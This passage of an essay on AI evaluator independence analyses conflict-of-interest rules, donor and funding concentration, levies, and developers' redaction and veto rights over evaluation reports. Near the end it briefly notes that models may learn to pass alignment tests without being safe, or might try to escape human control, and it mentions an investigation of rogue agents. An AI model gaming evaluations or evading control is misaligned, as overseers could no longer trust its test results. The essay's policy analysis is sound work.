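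| Luke Hewitt | Consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion; contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model | Transluce's mental health report, which covered GPT-4o | Hewitt's website and OpenAI's system card |
| Tom Cunningham | Left OpenAI and joined METR | METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | Cunningham's website |

METR correctly answered "No" to the employment question in the first case, because someone discussing a job does not yet have it. METR also disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, where a careful reader could find them, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure as evidence. But someone who relied on the checklist would have been misled about the conflict.

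Discussing a job with the company under evaluation may well be a more serious conflict than having worked there. A former employee might feel loyal to old colleagues or hold a grudge, but an applicant could lose the chance of a job if the report annoys the company. Disclosure lets readers take this into account but leaves the incentive in place. Recusing the applicant until the talks end would remove the incentive, and the evaluator would usually be without one person for a short time.

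Hewitt contributed to the system card for GPT-4o and later helped to evaluate the model, whose risks he had already worked on for its developer. An assessor in that position may be reluctant to find something the earlier work missed, even with no money at stake. Bak-Coleman does not say whether Transluce's report mentioned the consulting.

Cunningham's case shows the gap most clearly. Cunningham wrote about the move to METR on a page dated September 2025, and METR began its review the following February. METR credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure" but does not mention the earlier job in its checklist, and the question did not require it to.

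Academic journals avoid this problem by asking about ties from before the work as well as current ones. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman also points to *JAMA* and reports never having read a conflict policy that ignored recent ties. Under the *PNAS* rule, Cunningham would clearly have had to declare the OpenAI job.

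The three examples show that the question is too narrow, though none shows that an assessor softened a finding. The Forum could fix the question by adding a checklist line that asks about past jobs, consulting and job talks over a fixed period.

### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer of the tested system but does not mention control by the developer's competitors. As Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic while Anthropic controlled one that assesses OpenAI, and neither arrangement would break the rule. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator only to disclose a competitor's equity.

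In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it to comply with AEF-1. But Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investor with a small stake may have very little influence.

A competitor with influence over an evaluator would usually push it towards harsh findings. Exaggerated findings can mislead the public, as lenient ones can, and an embedded evaluator learns secrets that would be valuable to a competitor. If two developers each controlled the other's evaluator, each would also have a reason to go easy on the other.

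Medicine has a workable rule for conflicts of interest. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they count ties to any company whose drug or device competes with a product being discussed. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could let a person with ties to a competitor explain technical points while others decide what the report concludes.

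That does not help when a competitor controls the whole organisation, since everyone there has the same conflict. The simplest remedy is to extend section 2.2 to competitors. This would exclude very few evaluators, as long as the rule covered only control and left small investments to disclosure. The Forum has already moved in this direction for embedded evaluators. In its September letter, it objected to ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, not just the one under evaluation.

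### Family, friends and colleagues

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about personal relationships. In the invented case, the brother no longer owns shares, but his sister does, and no specific question covers her. Transluce's recusal rule would not automatically cover her either, because it counts the financial interests of spouses, equivalent partners and dependents, and an adult sister is usually none of these.

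Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are common and harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the independence rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

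METR disclosed these ties, but only in general terms. "Strong social ties" could mean former housemates or people who often have lunch together, and readers cannot tell whether the people involved worked on a particular evaluation. Full details would invade the privacy of staff and their friends. An evaluator could instead report how many assessors have a close relationship with someone at the developer, and whether those assessors were recused from questions about that person's work.

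A rule for partners, housemates and close relatives is more realistic than a ban on all friendships, and other professions already have such rules. It would affect few people on any one evaluation, and they could still evaluate a different developer. Banning friendships would be impractical because people who study AI risk have often attended the same universities, worked for the same organisations and gone to the same conferences.

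### The hope of future access

The brother in the invented case worries that the company will not invite him back. Real evaluators have the same worry, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure.

The criticism is largely right, but it applies more to how developers grant access than to the wording of AEF-1. Assessors can remove some conflicts by selling shares or leaving a project, but anyone who evaluates unreleased models will always need access to them. If every evaluator with this conflict withdrew, nobody would be left to do the work. Disclosure would not help much either, because every such evaluator would have to make the same statement.

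Adan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after studying twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They looked at who decided what to test and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Groups that controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. The researchers counted a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasted, because nobody could withdraw it at will. They counted free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control.

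These projects were very different from METR's work at Anthropic, and the authors judged independence from documents, without measuring whether pressure had changed anyone's findings. But their distinction is useful for AEF-1, because the standard can record whether an evaluator had enough access for one report, while the pressure comes from uncertainty about access for the next one. A developer could reduce that pressure in two ways that an evaluator cannot manage alone, by guaranteeing access to several future models or by letting someone else choose the evaluators, as Gujarat's regulator does for pollution auditors.

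### Donors' undisclosed stakes

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In the invented case, the father is a possible investor in the company, and his charity pays for the company's evaluation. Section 2.2 does not clearly apply, because the money comes from a charity, not the developer.

Transluce partly addresses this problem by disclosing its income from developers and their employees. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI provided more than a third of its 2025 revenue. But its policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they donated. This leaves out investors who never worked there, and former employees who still hold large amounts of stock, even if they resigned only a week before donating.

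A stricter rule on donors could reduce funding if some donors refused to reveal their investments, but it would not reduce the supply of expert assessors, because donors do not carry out the tests. Evaluators could limit the burden by asking only their largest donors whether they hold substantial stakes in the developers under evaluation, and publishing the answers without the amounts.

### Minimum standards and scarce experts

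The best defence of AEF-1 is that it sets minimum conditions, as its title indicates. SecureBio and Transluce have added to them, and the AI Evaluator Forum acknowledged in September that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective. A short list of modest requirements is also easier for new evaluators to adopt.

This defence is reasonable for rules that are hard to get right, such as those on friendship. It is less convincing for recent jobs and control by competitors, which ordinary conflict policies in science and medicine already cover. Readers may also see a completed checklist as proof of independence, even though the standard calls its requirements a minimum.

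The shortage of experts is a better argument against some of the stricter rules. People who know how to test the most advanced models often learned how by working for the companies that build them. If the 48-month period that *PNAS* uses for disclosure were used to bar people from evaluations, a ban in December 2026 would reach back to December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An evaluator could hire almost nobody who had worked on modern chatbots at a developer, unless the ban covered only evaluations of that person's former employer.

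Requiring disclosure over the same period would exclude no one, so the Forum could ask about four years of jobs and consulting. It could require recusal only for current employment, talks about a job, substantial equity and a shorter period after someone leaves the developer under evaluation. An evaluator that still could not find enough people could use a conflicted expert as an adviser, as long as someone without the conflict wrote the conclusions.

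## Disclosing where an evaluator's money comes from

An evaluator can take assessors with personal ties to a developer off a project, but removing people does not resolve a funding conflict, because the same money pays everyone. Readers therefore need to know how much of an evaluator's income depends on the developers it evaluates. That share varies greatly with what the evaluator counts.

### What a disclosure should count

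Money and other support can reach an evaluator from AI developers in at least five ways:

- Fees. A developer pays for an evaluation or for other work, and can hire someone else next time.
- Donations from developers. These should include gifts from charities that a developer's leaders also run. Transluce's policy treats the OpenAI Foundation as a developer for this reason.
- Donations from developers' employees. The company doesn't direct these gifts, but employees often own shares, so a damaging report could cost them money.
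- Grants from foundations whose donors own stakes in developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tallinn also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety organisations, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.
- Free computing credits. A developer lets the evaluator use its models without paying.

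Credits are hard to count because no money changes hands. Suppose an evaluator raises $8 million in donations from people with no ties to AI companies, and developers give it credits worth $2 million at list prices. The evaluator would report that 0% of its support came from developers if it counted only cash, and 20% if it included the credits. The credits cost the developers less than $2 million to provide, but the evaluator would have to pay the list price if the developers withdrew them.

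The purpose of the credits also matters. An evaluator needs credits to test a developer's model, so credits for testing are part of its access to the model. Credits for unrelated research or everyday programming save the evaluator money and are closer to a donation. A useful disclosure would report the two separately, with the list price of each.

### Transluce's 2025 figures

In 2025, Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees, 32% from Anthropic employees and none from AI developers themselves. The employees gave their own money as unrestricted donations, so they could not reserve it for particular projects. Transluce also refuses funding that would give the funder editorial control.

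Transluce would report 0% dependence on developers under a rule that counted only corporate payments, and 38% under one that also counted money from developers' employees. Both figures would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would think Transluce had no financial ties to the industry.

Even 38% may be too low, because the other 62% can include donations from former employees who still hold shares.

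The policy also doesn't reveal how many employees gave. If 200 people at Anthropic gave similar amounts, none of them would have much influence alone, but if one person gave most of the 32%, Transluce might find it hard to replace that donor.

### Measuring concentration

Economists have a simple measure of how far a few companies dominate a market, and it works equally well for funders. Write each funder's share of the evaluator's income as a fraction, square the fractions and add them up:

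H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 when all the money comes from one funder and approaches 0 when it comes from many small ones. The effective number of funders, 1/H, is how many equal-sized funders would produce the same concentration. Squaring each funder's share gives large funders extra weight, which makes sense because an evaluator can survive losing a small funder more easily than losing a dominant one.

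If four funders each give 25% of an evaluator's money, H is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the effective number of funders is 4. If one gives 70% and the other three give 10% each, H is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number falls to about 1.9. The evaluator is then about as exposed as if it had two equal funders.

The calculation treats funders as independent, but they may not be. For example, four foundations might each provide 25% of an evaluator's funding and keep most of their endowments in the same developer's stock. A report that lowered the stock price would cost all four money and leave them with less to give the following year, so they could react in the same way without coordinating. To account for this, an evaluator can combine funders that have the same major interest before squaring their percentages.

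| Sources of income | H | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| Four unconnected funders, 25% each | 0.25 | 4 |
| One funder with 70%, three with 10% each | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Four funders with 25% each, two invested in the same developer | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| Four funders with 25% each, all invested in the same developer | 1 | 1 |

Counting funders with a stake in the same developer as a single funder gives a worst-case figure, since a foundation with 5% of its endowment in the developer has much less at stake than one with 90%. An evaluator could publish the figure both with these funders combined and with them counted separately.

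Transluce's figures are too incomplete to calculate H. If each company's employees count as a single funder, they add 0.32² + 0.06², or 0.106, to H. If one unconnected donor gave the other 62% of revenue, H would be 0.49 and the effective number about 2. If thousands of unconnected small donors gave it, the effective number would be more than 9. Readers need the shares of the other large funders to tell which is closer to the truth. Donors who want privacy could still be listed as "Foundation A, 31%, holds shares in Anthropic".

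Concentration of funding also matters across the whole field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. A small group of outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of the evaluators whose work they cited. The outside organisations' funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. These results cover only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so they could miss private links between funders that look separate.

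### How accountants limit dependence

The international code of ethics for accountants goes beyond disclosure. An audit firm that gets more than 15% of its total fees from one listed company for two years in a row must tell the people who oversee the company and consider having an outside accountant review the audit. After five such years, the firm must normally give up the client.

The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is FAR.AI's self-imposed limit. In *We are committed to transparency*, it caps combined revenue from all for-profit AI developers and charities acting for them at 10% of its annual total. This is much stricter than the accountants' rule, which would let a firm take 14% from each of several clients.

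Neither limit would cover Anthropic employees' donations to Transluce. At 32%, they are more than twice the accountants' threshold, but they are personal gifts, not client fees. A limit for AI evaluators should count both gifts and fees if it is meant to keep an evaluator's survival from depending on any one developer's fortunes.

The accountants' threshold would also be hard to meet for an evaluator that relies on fees. If no client may provide more than 15% of its income, it needs at least seven clients. Transluce's policy lists seven companies as examples of leading developers, so the evaluator would have to work for all seven and earn a similar share of its income from each. A limit like FAR.AI's is realistic only for organisations with substantial other income, usually from philanthropy.

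### What evaluators disclose

METR has the strictest rule on donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It once accepted them, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post that it was open to gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction.

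METR names many of its supporters on its website, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, which provided its first large grant. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Barnes listed free access to their models among METR's conflicting incentives.

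METR's list shows that it has many funders but gives no amounts, so readers cannot calculate what share of its funding comes from each or tell whether it could keep operating without the largest. The list also includes grants recommended by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and money from pooled funds, whose original donors METR doesn't name.

Apollo Research prefers to charge for its evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. One advantage of charging a normal price over working for free is that charity does not subsidise the developer.

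In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors led by the firm 50Y to build products that monitor AI agents, while donors continued to support some of its research. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* describes an earlier grant of $2,178,700. Apollo names its main investors but does not disclose what shares of its revenue come from fees, products and donations.

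Those shares matter because Apollo wants to sell its products first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which could include companies it evaluates. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem when Enron paid it more for other work than for auditing. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and can put its mission first. These directors may help Apollo resist commercial pressure, but readers would still need to know how much a developer under evaluation spends on Apollo's products.

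SecureBio charges some developers and not others, and every public report it publishes discloses whether it was paid. Readers see this information next to the findings it might affect. The disclosure would be more useful if it gave the fee as a share of SecureBio's annual income, since a $200,000 payment matters much more to an organisation with a budget of $1 million than to one with a budget of $20 million.

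Epoch AI's *Funders* already uses a fuller format, listing the donors that gave the research organisation $70,000 or more, with dates and amounts. It shows three contributions from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in 2026, totalling about $26.1 million, including $22.7 million in October. If evaluators published lists like this, along with their total income and their donors' major stakes in developers, anyone could work out how concentrated their funding is.

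### Bak-Coleman's map of the money

In the first of the two essays on AI evaluation, Bak-Coleman found some of the same people at several of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads the evaluation organisation Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants for AI safety.

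Many of the donors belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. It treats the risk of an AI catastrophe as one of its priorities. Bak-Coleman describes a loop in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The essay asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies, "Carboniferous Giving" as the charity and "Cleaner Futures" as the evaluator, which few people would call independent.

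Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some investors can no longer profit personally because they have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Bak-Coleman argues that individual intentions matter less than the structure and whether the public can trust it. Another reason to keep counting these stakes is that a foundation that owns shares in a developer has more to give away when the shares rise, even if nobody gets richer.

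The oil comparison works less well for donors' motives. The owner of an oil company has little reason to pay for alarming research about oil, whereas many donors to AI evaluators give because they fear AI, and might welcome an alarming report. An evaluator could therefore feel pressure to exaggerate a danger that worries its donors while being lenient toward a developer they have invested in. Disclosure helps readers look for both kinds of bias, but they cannot learn from it which is stronger.

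A map of connections also doesn't distinguish a small grant from most of an evaluator's budget. Close funding ties do not always produce favorable results. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first but has also lowered Anthropic's rating three times. Anthropic may deserve first place, or SaferAI may have been too lenient despite lowering the rating. We can't tell which without another rater that has no such tie.

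### Political attacks and the evaluators' answers

The same connections became a political issue in September 2026, when developers promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

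Some of the attacks had little to do with financial independence. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) complained that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither point gives METR a reason to favour a developer.

The critic Kevin Bass (2026) made a more relevant allegation, that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock and was by far the largest funder of a network that included METR. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's own account contradicts this. It reports taking no money from AI companies, and it names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, which recommends Good Ventures' grants, among its supporters. But METR also thanks "many others"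 without naming them. It could answer Bass more convincingly by publishing how much its largest donors gave and any stakes they hold in Anthropic.

METR's defenders also argue that the field has always been small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that former employees of leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. That is a good reason to hire them, but not a reason to take money from people who still own shares in the developers. METR's ban on employee donations shows that an evaluator can hire from the industry without raising money from its current staff.

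Barnes's post explains the drawback of such a ban. METR competes with developers for researchers, and developers can pay far more. An evaluator that turns down donations from developers' employees may have to do without some of the people who could find a serious problem.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit. One of Redwood's researchers later joined two from METR for a six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the roughly $7 billion Coefficient has given away since 2014 came from a Facebook fortune. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the idea that it serves a developer's interests, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also defended philanthropy by saying it can act before governments do.

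Redwood's accounts show the danger of relying on a few large grants. Its annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and it kept working by spending its savings.

Future donations may depend much more on AI companies. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that in a year would release $37 billion. If AI shares fell sharply, evaluators could lose funding just as developers came under pressure to save money on safety. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the related worry that donations from a developer's employees could become the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it. Transluce already receives almost a third of its revenue from one developer's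 employees.

### Pooled funds and levies

An evaluator that disclosed every donation and financial stake would still depend on its funding. Several proposals would reduce this dependence by not letting the companies that pay for evaluations choose their evaluators.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

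Under this plan, no developer could punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But a developer could leave the fund after a bad report, or threaten to, and the threat would be serious if that developer provided most of the money. The fund could reduce this risk by collecting several years' contributions in advance. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The money was meant to last six years, and the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

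Under a compulsory levy, developers could no longer threaten to leave an evaluator and take their money with them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a law that would make companies pay fees based on the expected amount and difficulty of evaluation work. A separate fund administrator, governed by neither companies nor evaluators, would collect the money and assign evaluators. A public body would approve the administrator's budget and fees. Two of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which could benefit from such a fund, but this doesn't weaken the case for preventing developers from choosing their own evaluators.

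The paper's main American precedents show that a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight. They provide less evidence for the other half of the plan, which relies on an administrator to choose well among outside evaluators. Public companies must pay fees to the US audit board, but they still choose their own auditors. Drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the agency does the reviewing itself.

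A levy could fail if developers gained influence over the administrator, or if its managers refused work to evaluators they disliked. An evaluator funded entirely by the levy would score 1, the worst possible score, for its effective number of funders. That would be acceptable only if the administrator had no stake in the results and had to follow published rules. The concentration measure shows how much an evaluator would suffer if a funder left, but not whether the funder has a reason to leave.

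### Public money

Governments can also fund evaluators from general taxation, as they do for the UK and US institutes. Ministers and legislators, rather than developers, then have a say over the money. They could cut the budget after an embarrassing report or exclude evaluators for their political associations. The attacks on effective altruism make such exclusion plausible in the United States.

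Low public pay is another weakness. Berger said the American and British institutes had struggled to keep staff, who can earn much more at a developer. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests that the body that approves evaluators might need protection from government salary caps as well as political changes.

Mixed funding could limit both problems. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. An AI evaluator with similar funding would be less vulnerable to a decision by government or industry alone, although both could still withdraw together if they were hostile to it.

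### Letting a third party choose

A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing who does it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an outside review of a financial firm, choose the reviewer and charge the firm for it. Factories in Gujarat can no longer choose their pollution auditors either.

A company that can shop around for an evaluator will tend to find one that gives the answer it wants. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could try another, so an agency that stayed strict lost the business.

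*Key Institutional Considerations* describes how assignment could work for AI. Evaluators would submit plans for a particular evaluation, and a committee would rule out those without the necessary skills or security, then compare prices among the rest. A developer could object to the chosen evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for reporting more failures.

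This system would need enough good evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had plenty of audit firms, but very few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If only two could do a particular job, the developer would have a good idea which one it would get, and both would still have reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The committee would also need experts who understood the plans, and many of these experts would come from the same small community as the evaluators.

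The developer would still control the model. It could accept an assigned evaluator, pay the full fee into the fund, and provide only two days of access to a version that refuses most of the test questions. A third party that assigns evaluators therefore also needs the power to set minimum terms of access.

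## The right to publish: review, redaction and veto

A contract may still keep an evaluator with secure funding and good access to a model from telling anyone what it found. Developers that share unreleased models usually want to read the report before the public does. The contract may only let them point out mistakes, or it may let them cut passages or block the report.

### From total confidentiality to free publication

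Publication terms range from complete secrecy to complete freedom, and readers should draw different conclusions under each.

| Terms | What a favourable report suggests | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Total confidentiality | Very little, because only the developer can announce a result | Nothing |
| Publication subject to the developer's veto | The evaluator probably believes it, but the developer may have blocked worse reports | Bad news, if readers know that a test took place |
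| Open-ended redaction | Little, because the developer may have removed the contrary evidence | Little, because heavy cuts can make a report not worth publishing |
| Redaction, with a right to say that it happened and whether it mattered | A good deal, if the evaluator states that nothing important is missing | Possible bad news, if the evaluator normally publishes |
| Redaction only on listed grounds and by a deadline | The evaluator's full view, apart from gaps with a known reason | After the deadline, probably the evaluator's own choice |
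| Publication without review | The evaluator's own view, including any mistakes | The evaluator's own choice |

A veto can distort the public record even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators report on 100 tests, with 70 favourable results and 30 alarming ones, and developers block 20 of the alarming reports. About 88% of the published reports (70 of 80) would then be favourable, compared with 70% of all the reports.

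A developer with an open-ended right to redact can distort a single report. It could keep the conclusion that a risk is low but remove the tests that made the evaluator less sure of it. Almost everything about an unreleased model is non-public, so a right to redact any non-public information can come close to a veto.

A developer with good results has every reason to release them, so if readers know that an evaluation took place but see no report, they could reasonably suspect that the results were bad. They can't draw that inference if they don't know about the evaluation. A public register of evaluations, like medicine's register of trials, would therefore give developers more reason not to veto publication.

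A right to disclose redactions helps most when the evaluator always uses it. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note, so readers could not assume that an unmarked passage was complete. METR's later agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this right in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

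Knowing what kind of material was cut also helps readers assess whether the cuts affected a report's conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts to its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

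Evaluators rarely get to publish without review unless the model is already public, as it was in METR's evaluations of Chinese models.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. The excerpts allow an evaluator to publish research based on its work for non-commercial purposes, if it discloses no confidential information without permission and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit it to those grounds for refusing approval. This gives OpenAI a legal veto, so METR had to rely on an informal understanding when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

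The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, everything they produce, and any work the evaluator creates with them. A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the date the evaluator wants to publish, so part of the definition stops applying if the evaluator waits for the launch. But OpenAI may never release earlier checkpoints or versions that lack safeguards. Another excerpt makes the terms of the contract confidential too, so an evaluator bound by it could not tell readers about the veto unless OpenAI agreed.

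Under one excerpted term, most confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI shares the information, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. METR would therefore have to wait until August 2027 to freely discuss most of what it learned about GPT-5 in August 2025. It was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol by June 2026, so the information would come out too late to affect decisions about GPT-5.

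The same excerpt permits disclosures required by law or court order, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A court could therefore obtain evidence that readers cannot see. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and their wording suggests that they come from different contracts, so some evaluators may be bound by the restrictions without the two-year limit.

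In practice, OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. It deserves some credit for publishing the contract excerpts, since most developers keep theirs private and outsiders have to rely on summaries.

### Other developers' terms

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, compared eight developers' external testing in 2025. Much of its information came from the companies' own answers to a survey.

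| Developer | Could outside evaluators publish? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Without approval if they independently tested the released model; with approval for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff wrote the reports and did not name the evaluators |
| xAI | Yes, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Yes, without approval once the model was out |
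| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | The comparison found no mention of external testing |

Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods, but company experts then rated how harmful the results were. Readers of the reports learned the company's view of the evidence but could not ask the testers whether they agreed.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the most generous written terms. But the only evaluator it named was an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That evaluator might not need Z.ai's permission to publish, but it would still have to consider the ministry's wishes.

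The developer's summary also matters, because more people read a system card than a separate technical report. OpenAI let evaluators check its summaries for factual accuracy but had the final say on what went into the system card. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

Anthropic offered METR's embedded team better terms in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information set in advance. The categories are a weak limit because Anthropic decides what belongs in them. Three weeks later, in its assessment of AI research at the company, METR described a broader power to redact any non-public information, and Anthropic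 also judges its own requests under that description.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is more useful for access than for publication. Bank examiners keep most of what they learn confidential because they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. METR cannot order an AI company to change, so it relies much more on being able to show the public what is wrong.

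### The September letter

The transparency condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators would leave developers less discretion. Redactions would be time-limited and could protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Developers would also have to keep NDAs narrow and let evaluators describe the terms of their work. OpenAI's published confidentiality clause prevents evaluators from describing those terms.

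The letter's other conditions make it easier to use a right to publish. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit may withhold a finding it is entitled to publish, so the signatories want protection against retaliatory litigation. They also want evaluators to be free to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Otherwise a developer could quote the most favourable of several evaluators and leave readers to assume that the rest agreed.

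The letter sets principles, and a contract would have to fill in the details. "Intellectual property" could cover nearly everything about how a company trains a model. The word "critical" narrows this, but the letter does not say who decides what is critical. It also does not say how many days a developer should have.

### The case for developer review

Developers have four main reasons to read a report before publication: to remove dangerous details, protect trade secrets, maintain security and check factual accuracy. Evaluators accept most of these concerns. They disagree with developers mainly about who should decide what to remove.

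An evaluation of biological or cybersecurity risks can contain information that helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes in a report on third-party assessments that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help people exploit them. SecureBio decides what to withhold from its own reports by checking material against the BioTIER refusal set, an existing collection of hazardous biological content, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. They have less reason than the developer to treat an embarrassing detail as dangerous.

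Trade secrets are a harder case. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information they need and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A company that feared publication of its methods would share less, and evaluators would learn less. Redaction may also be justified on safety grounds. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because publishing them risked accelerating other developers. If those developers took fewer precautions, publication could increase the danger the evaluation was meant to reduce.

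The argument for redaction applies most strongly to the findings the public most needs. If AI is greatly speeding up a company's research, evidence of that risk is also evidence of a commercial advantage. A developer would ask for the same redactions whether it wanted to slow competitors down for safety or to beat them, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more.

Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the private evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. That would work better if the field had settled methods, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it has none for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. For example, good scores on alignment tests could mean that a model is safe or that its training taught it to pass those tests. METR acknowledged a similar difficulty at Anthropic, where much of the redacted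 evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but they could not see it.

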